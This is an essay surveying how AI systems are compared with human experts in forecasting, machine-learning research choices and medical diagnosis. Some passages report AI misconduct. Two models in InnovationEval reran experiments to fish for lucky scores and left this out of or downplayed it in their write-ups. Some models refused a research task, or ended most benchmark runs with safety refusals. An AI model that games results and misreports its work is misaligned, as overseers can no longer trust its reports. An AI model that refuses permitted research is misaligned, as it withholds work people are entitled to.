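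A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update objected that the benchmark put models at a disadvantage by comparing a single model with the median of many superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. The objection was fair for simple models, but the leading entries now pool forecasts too. Bastani and colleagues report that xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts and Cassi's combined several models. It would be cleaner to compare teams with teams and individuals with individuals, as the forecasting site Metaculus has done.

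### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus regularly invites ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer some of the questions in its tournaments for AI bots. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus forms the bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, because choosing the top ten on the shared questions would reward luck.

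The score compares the probabilities that the two teams assigned to the outcome that occurred. On yes-or-no questions, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. A score of zero means a tie. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score −22.

The bot team averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the next three tournaments. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −1.25 over 99 shared questions in spring 2026 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37). The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a summer score of −0.26, which means the bots put about a quarter of one percent less probability on the actual outcomes than the Pros did. That difference is well within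 chance (p = 0.935).

The Pros had a clearer lead over the bots as individuals than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. One reason is that Metaculus ranked forecasters by total score, which penalises missed questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions, but its average score was higher than those of six of the Pros. By summer, only four Pros ranked above every bot. Pooling more bots does not always help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, much worse than a team of the best ten.

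Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions. Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026, and on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first. De Neufville likens these placings to exhibition results rather than a stringent head-to-head test. The Pro comparison is more informative, and it supports the claim that bots match a strong human team on short-term questions, but not that they beat one.

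### The market price as a reference

Market prices are available immediately, whereas superforecasters are expensive and a new human round takes time to organise. A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 36 cents suggests a chance of about 36%. In a liquid market, this price can be an efficient reference, like a share price.

Not all prices in forecasting benchmarks meet that standard. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that prediction markets often match or beat polls, but that their prices are hard to interpret as probabilities when traders hold very different beliefs. Some of ForecastBench's market questions come from Manifold, where people trade with play money, and Metaculus, where they submit forecasts instead of trading. Correcting an obvious error on these sites may not earn anyone a profit.

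A market's last price before an event reflects news that an earlier forecaster could not have had. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the market price on the date the model's training data ends, and treats the final price as an upper bound on the human crowd's performance.

ForecastBench has a milder version of this problem. Participants receive a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, while the institute uses the price on the due date to set difficulty. According to Dominus, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 on resolved questions and the newer one had a score of 0.0767.

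This affects the most striking result in Dominus's analysis. Of the 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after the correction for multiple tests. The test used the newer market price, although Dominus describes the result as losing to the price the forecasters had been shown. A forecaster who copied the older price would have scored about 0.0076 worse than the newer price, so some of the 442 may have lost only to later information. The same difference in timing makes it harder to show that anyone beat the price they saw. In a separate count that corrects for this, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than someone copying the older price.

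### Why copying a price scores well

Someone who copies a market price can have a better expected Brier score than someone who researches the question independently, even though the copier contributes nothing. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and the market price is 65%. Copying the price gives an expected score of 0.2125, only slightly worse than the 0.21 expected from forecasting the true chance. Someone whose independent research leads to a forecast of 85% has an expected score of 0.2325.

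Many market questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that half had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so a forecaster could get an excellent score on those just by copying the price. The following figures for market questions are from August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
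| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that participants saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did hardly better than a coin toss on these questions when they weren't shown a price. Most of their apparent skill came from seeing the price, yet they would have done better by copying it exactly. The human forecasters saw prices too, and one superforecaster, explaining a forecast, called a price of 36% "about right."

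Good Judgment suspects that leading AI systems mostly copy the market prices they see. It notes that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A high correlation can't prove copying, because two good forecasters will often agree. But when the forecasts match the prices this closely, the model's score reveals little about its own judgment.

Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's doesn't solve the problem, because on a shared set of questions it subtracts the same amount from everyone and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group that builds forecasting systems, instead fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then adds the AI's forecast and measures how much the predictions improve.

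Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding the forecasts of frontier AI models raised the probability assigned to the actual outcomes by about 0.1%, with no upward trend over two years. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, but that figure comes from only one round and 23 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. AI systems that did their own research and used tools did somewhat better than the standard models, though the evidence was weak.

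Other results also suggest that research helps. On 1,610 questions from liquid markets, Alur and colleagues' system, which searches the news, was less accurate than the market price. But combining the two gave better forecasts than the price alone, so the system must have added something the price lacked. An AI can therefore have useful judgment even when it scores worse than the market. Murphy's system scored 2.3 index points above the market price on 200 questions, too small a difference to rule out chance.

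Trading profits would be stronger evidence, because a forecaster that only copies the market price earns nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If the account is accurate, the AI was finding real errors in prices. It would not have to beat the market on most questions, because a trader can bet on only the few where the price looks wrong. The founder said he could not repeat the result because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

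### Judgments that never resolve

ForecastBench includes some questions about events ten years away, but its first round was in July 2024, so even its three-year forecasts can't be scored before July 2027. Its results so far are for near-term events, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to distant ones.

One attempt to use near-term accuracy to judge long-term forecasts began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of their near-term questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. These results give little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risks.

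When the outcome of a forecast isn't known, people tend to judge the forecast by whether other forecasters agree with it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring only if the three don't share an error, which nobody can check for many years.

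Top human and AI forecasters have shared an error about AI itself. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), they have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance sometimes happen, but repeated misses in the same direction are a predictable error that a good average score on other subjects would not reveal.

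Conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election, can be scored only if the condition comes true. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

Even a conditional forecast that resolves may not answer the causal question a decision-maker cares about. A party might win because the economy is already weak, and the economy might then stay weak whoever governs. A forecaster could correctly predict hard times after the party's victory without knowing whether the victory caused them. To score the causal judgment directly, researchers would need to see what happened after the party lost the same election. They can do this in a strategy game by returning to a saved position and changing one thing, but they cannot rerun a real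 election.

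## Machine-learning experiments: choosing what to run

Researchers can run most machine-learning experiments, including those that someone advised against. This lets them score part of research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Some tests of taste compare a model's choices with human judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) checks whether a model prefers the same proposals as experts, and other tests check whether it can pick out the papers that later gained many citations. TasteVal, a benchmark from October 2026, instead gives people and AI models the same problem and computing time, then measures the quality of each solution.

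### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes eight tasks modelled on work at AI companies, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The tasks are secret so that no model can learn the solutions in training. In the one published example, which is not part of the benchmark, the contestant receives about five billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and selects 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in the nine languages, weighted equally. The contestant must decide which junk to remove and how often to repeat the Zulu text, which has only 12 million tokens.

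Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The Researcher, either a human expert or the AI model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Researcher may not write or run the code for it.
2. A monitoring model rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate details of the code.
3. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on one H100, a high-end AI chip. It doesn't know whether its instructions came from a person or a model.
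4. The Coder reports the results without interpreting them.
5. The Researcher chooses the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the attempt has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from a second, hidden set. Since every Researcher works through the same Coder, differences in the results should reflect the choice of experiments rather than programming skill.

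For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and did not allow AI help with designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

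### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the best expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the calculation uses the final score of the weaker one. It counts the full 40 hours for the weaker attempt and only the hours the stronger one took to reach that score. A model that finishes with a score the expert reached after 10 hours gets 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. A direct comparison with the expert can't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score, so they compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units.

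Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. The best, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

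The models' final scores have not accelerated in this way. They have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. Opus 5.5 averages 1.14.

Both trends can be real because progress slows during an attempt. If an expert's last 20 hours bring only a small improvement, a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score in half the time. The formula also exaggerates small differences in final score. Suppose an expert and a model both make their last improvement after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2 if its final score is slightly higher than the expert's, but 20/40 = 0.5 if it is slightly lower. Averaging over many attempts softens this jump, but some of the recent acceleration could come from models passing the level of the reference. The multiplier helps estimate how much computing time a laboratory would save,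 but the 14% advantage in final scores is easier to interpret as evidence of better judgment.

### How strong the evidence is

The comparison is demanding because it sets a model's average attempt against the best human attempt, but there were only about three experts per task. The best of three randomly chosen experts will, on average, be better than 75% of the field, and it would take nineteen to raise that to 95%. The interval for Opus 5.5 also treats the human scores as fixed, so it leaves out chance variation in which experts took part. The result supports a claim that Opus 5.5 outperforms a typical expert on these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about how Opus 5.5 compares with the best expert in the field.

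The experts may also have needed time to get used to the set-up. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposals per attempt, mostly for vagueness, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no chip time. They were 69% less frequent in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten.

Multipliers for the same model often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a different set of eight tasks could have produced quite a different average. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its multiplier was nearly the same (2.25) when Jaffe and Sherburn based every score on the other seven. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the figure for any one model.

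They also chose tasks with quick, reliable feedback, where scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. To find out how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method and all scores from the models on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts had also worked with scores, so the 0.54 doesn't show that the model would lose to experts who worked without them.

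An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including pay. Models might do better if more were spent on them. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it cost 53% more and was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain.

Success on these tasks did not require invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, and most combined known methods. The strongest experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

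### Predicting the result first

A researcher who can predict what an experiment will show can skip running it. Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether language models can make such predictions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They described two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which did better on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. The resulting system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

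Models without the extra training scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they asked each question twice, reversing the order of the methods the second time, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so these models may have had some skill that their inconsistency hid.

For the human comparison, 25 experts answered questions about 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each pair and about nine minutes per answer. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss, and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). A gap of seven questions is probably too small to rule out chance. Using only the top-scoring expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, gives 27 correct answers. Individual experts matched their own group's majority 75% of the time, compared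 with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the 77%, because every test pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. Shortcuts are harder to exclude. Authors usually report that their own method won, so a system could do well by recognising which method was theirs. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods didn't mislead the system. They also used an AI model to suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

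The cleanest test used 33 pairs of ideas, each with one idea that had never been published. The system got 21 right (63.6%), but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Later work suggests that models predict better when they can learn from the results of earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 experiments. Giving a model lessons from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27, and could help more than switching models.

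### BrainBench and its successors

BrainBench, a neuroscience test, made this way of comparing models with experts well known. The test, described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), used 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Specialists changed the findings in each abstract, for instance from "decreases" to "increases", but left the background and methods alone. Models and human experts then had to pick the original. The 171 human experts were right 63.4% of the time and the language models 81.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human figure to 66.2%.

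The models didn't answer a question. Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

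Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the test items. A text that a model has memorised has low perplexity even though an ordinary compression program can't shrink it much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test items did not. They also trained a small model from scratch without the test items, and it too beat the experts.

But the abstracts may contain hints. Scientists write the background after they know the result, and may mention facts that point to it. Someone planning an experiment doesn't have these hints. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models combine the findings with the background and methods, but the same drop would occur if the background hinted at the answer. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also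 did very well on BrainBench, so a high score doesn't require anything like a scientist's way of reading.

In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. This difference matters because a laboratory can skip an experiment only if it knows that the prediction is reliable. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests newer models on laboratory results, but Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing for safety reasons, so only 28 of its 116 tasks allow a comparison of all thirteen model configurations.

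### Why InnovationEval gave a different answer

In the same month as TasteVal, the research organisation Epoch AI published a much less flattering result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the TasteVal budget. Each model had to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing method. The evaluation compared their techniques with SDPO, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

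Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took TasteVal, where its final scores averaged 92% of the best expert's and its compute multiplier was 0.59. So neither benchmark showed this model outperforming its human reference, and part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different models. The benchmarks' different starting points probably explain much of the gap between 92% and 15%. TasteVal measures improvement over a naive solution, and a contestant can achieve most of that improvement by combining known methods well. InnovationEval starts from a strong method, so further progress is more likely to need a new idea.

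The human references also differ. TasteVal used experts who agreed to take part, whereas Epoch AI chose a paper that had already succeeded. Many human research projects fail, and most teams given the same starting point and budget might not have matched SDPO either.

The models' weakness at interpreting results also did more damage in InnovationEval. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left its repeats out.

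Finally, InnovationEval requires the model to carry out its own ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but Owen and Bye found that they fell short of the original result, so execution was part of the problem. Execution mattered little on TasteVal's smaller tasks, where Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote the code itself (0.80) as when it worked through the Coder (0.84).

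*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar failure on two research questions from unpublished papers. Over six days the agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the work. They knew the questions better than anyone, but they might have undervalued a good approach that differed from their own.

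## Medical diagnosis when the true answer is often unconfirmed

Doctors often can't confirm a diagnosis, because the test would be dangerous or expensive, or because the patient has already recovered. Researchers who test an AI on these unconfirmed cases have to rely on other doctors' opinions instead.

### A panel's opinion as the answer key

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied AI systems that choose among 419 skin conditions based on three photographs of a patient's skin. The answer key comes from dermatologists, who each rank the conditions they consider likely. The standard way to combine the rankings gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third for each third, and so on. The condition with the most points counts as the correct answer.

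In one case, six dermatologists assessed the same patient. Five listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, yet hemangioma ranked above melanoma in their combined assessment. Two AI models each offered three possible diagnoses. Both included hemangioma, so standard scoring counts both as correct, even though one omitted melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues account for the disagreement when scoring a model. They treat the lists as evidence of how plausible each condition is, sample many weightings of the conditions that fit this evidence, and score the model against the condition with the most weight in each. Scored this way, the model that left out melanoma got 0.70 or 0.52, depending on the statistical method, while the other got 1 or 0.99.

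The leading condition was in serious doubt for at least a quarter of the cases in the dataset. A model's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between plausible answer keys, and the standard method usually overestimated accuracy. The ranking of four models also changed when their top two or three diagnoses had to match the panel's. A developer who picks a model by its standard score may therefore pick a different one from a developer who cares about alternative diagnoses.

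Recruiting more dermatologists would not remove most of this doubt. Two dermatologists who reviewed particularly uncertain cases attributed the uncertainty mostly to missing information and inconclusive images, and seldom to their colleagues' mistakes. On such cases, the score can fail to distinguish experts from people who guess. If a panel is evenly split between two diagnoses, the best expert will match a randomly chosen member half the time, and so will someone who picks one of the two by coin toss. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that experts may score no better than random labellers when the answers are uncertain enough.

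When an AI is compared with individual dermatologists, a dermatologist whose vote is part of the answer key has an unfair advantage. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) avoids this with a leave-one-out design, which requires separate diagnoses from all three dermatologists on each case. Only 78 of the 318 cases that all three considered gradable met the study's requirements, and those 78 were harder than the excluded cases.

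### Cases with a confirmed answer

Other studies use only patients whose diagnosis doctors eventually established. Microsoft researchers published one in *Science* in October 2026. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, their system decides step by step what to ask the patient and which tests to order. On more than 300 unusual cases, it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences, which end by revealing the diagnosis, so the system could get credit for an answer most doctors would have rejected.

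This is good evidence that the system outperforms general physicians on difficult cases. It is weaker evidence about how the system compares with specialists, to whom a general physician would normally refer such patients. Journals also choose cases with instructive answers, which leaves out patients whose illness nobody ever explained and the many with ordinary illnesses. A system that suggests rare diseases too often could do well on the journal's cases and badly in a clinic. The system also outperformed physicians on scenarios from a database of emergency admissions, which partly addresses this concern.

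Even with a confirmed diagnosis, someone has to decide whether the AI's answer matches it closely enough. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), two physicians separately graded AI answers to written cases. Their grades for the final diagnoses OpenAI's o3 gave in English had a weighted kappa of 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was about zero for the list of alternative diagnoses, but this can happen even when two graders nearly always agree, if they give almost every answer the same mark.

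A model can also reach the right diagnosis after a poor consultation. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached the right diagnosis 90.7% of the time but passed only 29.4% of the tasks when passing also required taking the necessary history and carrying out the required clinical actions.

The test used to confirm a diagnosis may itself depend on opinion. Doctors usually confirm melanoma by having a pathologist examine a tissue sample. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel of pathologists agreed completely on 424 of 792 cases, and on only 10 of 73 melanomas that had not yet become invasive. The panel disagreed with the local pathologist's diagnosis in 14.9% of cases. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists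 re-examined 73 samples that were either skin cancers or warts. For four samples originally labeled as cancer, most of the specialists diagnosed a wart. For endometriosis, *The problem with the ‘truth’* notes that scans, surgery and tissue samples often give conflicting results, and proposes recording a probability instead of a yes or no.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates when nobody knows the right answers, and applied it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority opinion, and uses these answers to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

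In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing who is sick, if they give both tests to two populations where the disease is not equally common. Each patient has one of four pairs of results. The proportions of patients with each pair must add up to 100%, so each population gives three independent figures, six in all. The six unknowns are each test's error rate on sick patients, each test's error rate on healthy patients, and the frequency of the disease in each population. The method assumes that the tests err independently among patients with the same true condition and that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

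With three judges, one population can be enough to estimate each judge's accuracy. Suppose A, B and C answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes half the time. Suppose also that each judge is as accurate when the correct answer is yes as when it is no, and that the judges' errors are independent. A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 62%.

For each judge, let *e* be twice the accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. With independent errors, the *e* values of two judges multiply to give twice their agreement rate minus one:

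- *e*(A) × *e*(B) = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- *e*(A) × *e*(C) = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36
- *e*(B) × *e*(C) = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *e*(A)² = 0.72, so *e*(A) is about 0.85 and A's accuracy is about 92%. The same steps give 78% for B and 71% for C. If A is an AI and B and C are doctors, the calculation shows, without an answer key, that the AI is the most accurate of the three, even though it often disagrees with both doctors. A majority vote of the three would be right slightly less often than A alone.

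The same agreement rates would arise if all three judges were worse than chance, with accuracies of 8%, 22% and 29%, so the evaluator has to rule that out on other grounds. The calculation also needs many questions. With 150, a true agreement rate of 62% could easily be measured as 66%, which would lower the estimate of A's accuracy to 87%, or as 58%, which would raise it above 100%.

### When judges share errors

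The method fails if judges tend to be wrong about the same cases. For example, if B and C learned from the same textbook, they might both be wrong on 11% of questions, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. With all three true accuracies unchanged, B and C would then agree 72% of the time, and the calculation would produce the following estimates.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
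|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 92% | 81% |
| B | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| C | 71% | 71% | 79% |

B now appears to be the best judge. The data can't reveal the mistake, because three agreement rates can nearly always be fitted with three accuracies. A fourth judge would add three more rates but only one more unknown, so a poor fit could then reveal the problem. But some shared errors can't be detected from the pairwise rates. In the earlier example of experts with a blind spot on 20% of questions, this calculation would estimate the experts' accuracy at 92% when it is actually 72%, and the perfect judge's at 76%.

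AI systems share errors often enough to matter. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared the AI system Doctorina with physicians and several language models on 150 primary-care cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference in 82% of cases and the physicians' in 57%. The counts imply that Doctorina and the language model Kimi both missed the reference diagnosis in 15 cases, when about six would be expected if their errors were independent. Doctorina and Anthropic's Opus both missed it in 16, compared with an expected seven. This excess is about as large as the one that distorted the calculation above. Some cases are probably hard for every system, and in others the reference may be wrong, which would look exactly like a shared error.

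*From ABCD to AI* reports a more worrying example from skin cancer. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 all classified the same 20 malignant lesions as benign, 40% of the malignant lesions in the test. A hospital that consulted all three models as a safeguard would have seen them agree on the wrong answer for each of these lesions.

Judges can also split into groups that agree internally but not with each other. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence*, a study of nail disorders, measured agreement with AC1, a relative of kappa. Agreement was 0.63 among several AI models and 0.51 among dermatologists, but −0.08 between the two groups. The interval around the last figure is very wide (−0.58 to 0.43), so the split may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, a method that assumes independent errors would tend to favour whichever group is larger or more uniform. Nail specialists agreed with one another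 more than the members of either group did (0.80), which could reflect greater skill or shared training.

Judges with fully independent errors are hard to find. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) reports that none of the sets of classifiers in its experiments had exactly independent errors. Exact independence is a strict standard, though, because chance alone produces some correlation in any finite test.

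### What logic alone can rule out

Some conclusions need no assumption about independence. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm that goes off when judges disagree too much for all of them to meet a chosen standard. If two judges are each right at least 90% of the time, they can disagree on at most 20% of questions, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. A and B disagree on 26%, so at least one of them is right less than 90% of the time, whatever the right answers are.

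Even the totals of a single judge's answers rule out some possibilities. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives the example of a judge who answered "a" four times and "b" six times on a ten-question test. There are 286 possible combinations of how many correct answers are "a" and how many of each kind the judge got right, but only 35 fit these totals. For instance, if seven of the correct answers are "a", the judge must have missed at least three of them.

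These conclusions are certain but weak. In the example with three judges, A could be perfect, which would make B right 74% of the time and C 68%. But C could also be perfect, with A at 68% and B at 62%. A came out as the best only under the assumption that the judges' errors were independent. The alarm also doesn't show which judge is at fault, and it does not go off when all the judges agree on a wrong answer. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a doubtful answer key as one more judge, since an alarm may mean that the key is wrong. That would suit the tissue samples where most specialists disagreed with the original label.

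### How many confirmed answers a panel can replace

A more practical approach is to collect many easily obtained opinions and use a few confirmed diagnoses to correct them. Suppose a panel reviews an AI's diagnoses of 10,000 patients and marks 88% as correct. For another 200 patients, whose true diagnoses doctors have confirmed, the panel marked 90% of the AI's diagnoses as correct, but only 84% were. The panel overestimated the AI's accuracy by six percentage points in this smaller group, so the corrected estimate of its accuracy for the 10,000 is 82%.

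In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on how many confirmed answers any such correction can save. The proof covers judges who mark each answer right or wrong, and methods whose estimates are correct on average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, adding the judge's marks can make each confirmed answer as informative as at most 1/(1 − ρ²) confirmed answers alone. If the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the AI's answers are, ρ² cannot exceed one half. In that case, a study that would need 1,000 confirmed diagnoses without the panel needs at least 500 with it, however many opinions the panel gives.

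If an AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who approves every answer is also right 90% of the time but provides no information. The most useful judge with 90% accuracy catches every mistake but wrongly rejects an equal number of correct answers. Half of this judge's objections are then false, and the saving is only 44%.

Skipping the correction can be much worse. Dorner and colleagues consider a group of AI models answering yes-or-no questions, where every model is right whenever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. If the judge's answers are used as the key, each of those additional correct answers is marked wrong, so the ranking is exactly reversed. They also ranked ten leading models on a multiple-choice knowledge test, using the answers of a model with 79% accuracy as the key. The resulting order was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

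In the experiments, using judges that gave yes-or-no marks reduced the number of confirmed answers needed by less than half, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability helped somewhat, but the limit still applied to judges no better than the model under test.

The limit rises when the judge is better than the AI. If the judge makes half as many errors as the AI, each confirmed answer can be as useful as up to four. The judge doesn't have to be a better diagnostician if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and Dorner and colleagues exempt such tasks from the limit. A doctor who reads a patient's records a year later, after the disease has progressed or the treatment has worked, has an easier task than the doctor or AI that made the original diagnosis.

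## Research ideas judged by what later happened to them

A research idea is easier to judge after someone has tried it. Trying an idea can take months, so most studies of AI's research ideas rely on experts' first impressions or on existing records such as citations and journal decisions. One pair of studies measured how misleading first impressions can be.

### The same ideas before and after execution

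In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-technology researchers to write one idea each, mostly for new ways of prompting AI models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them through pairwise comparisons. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin.

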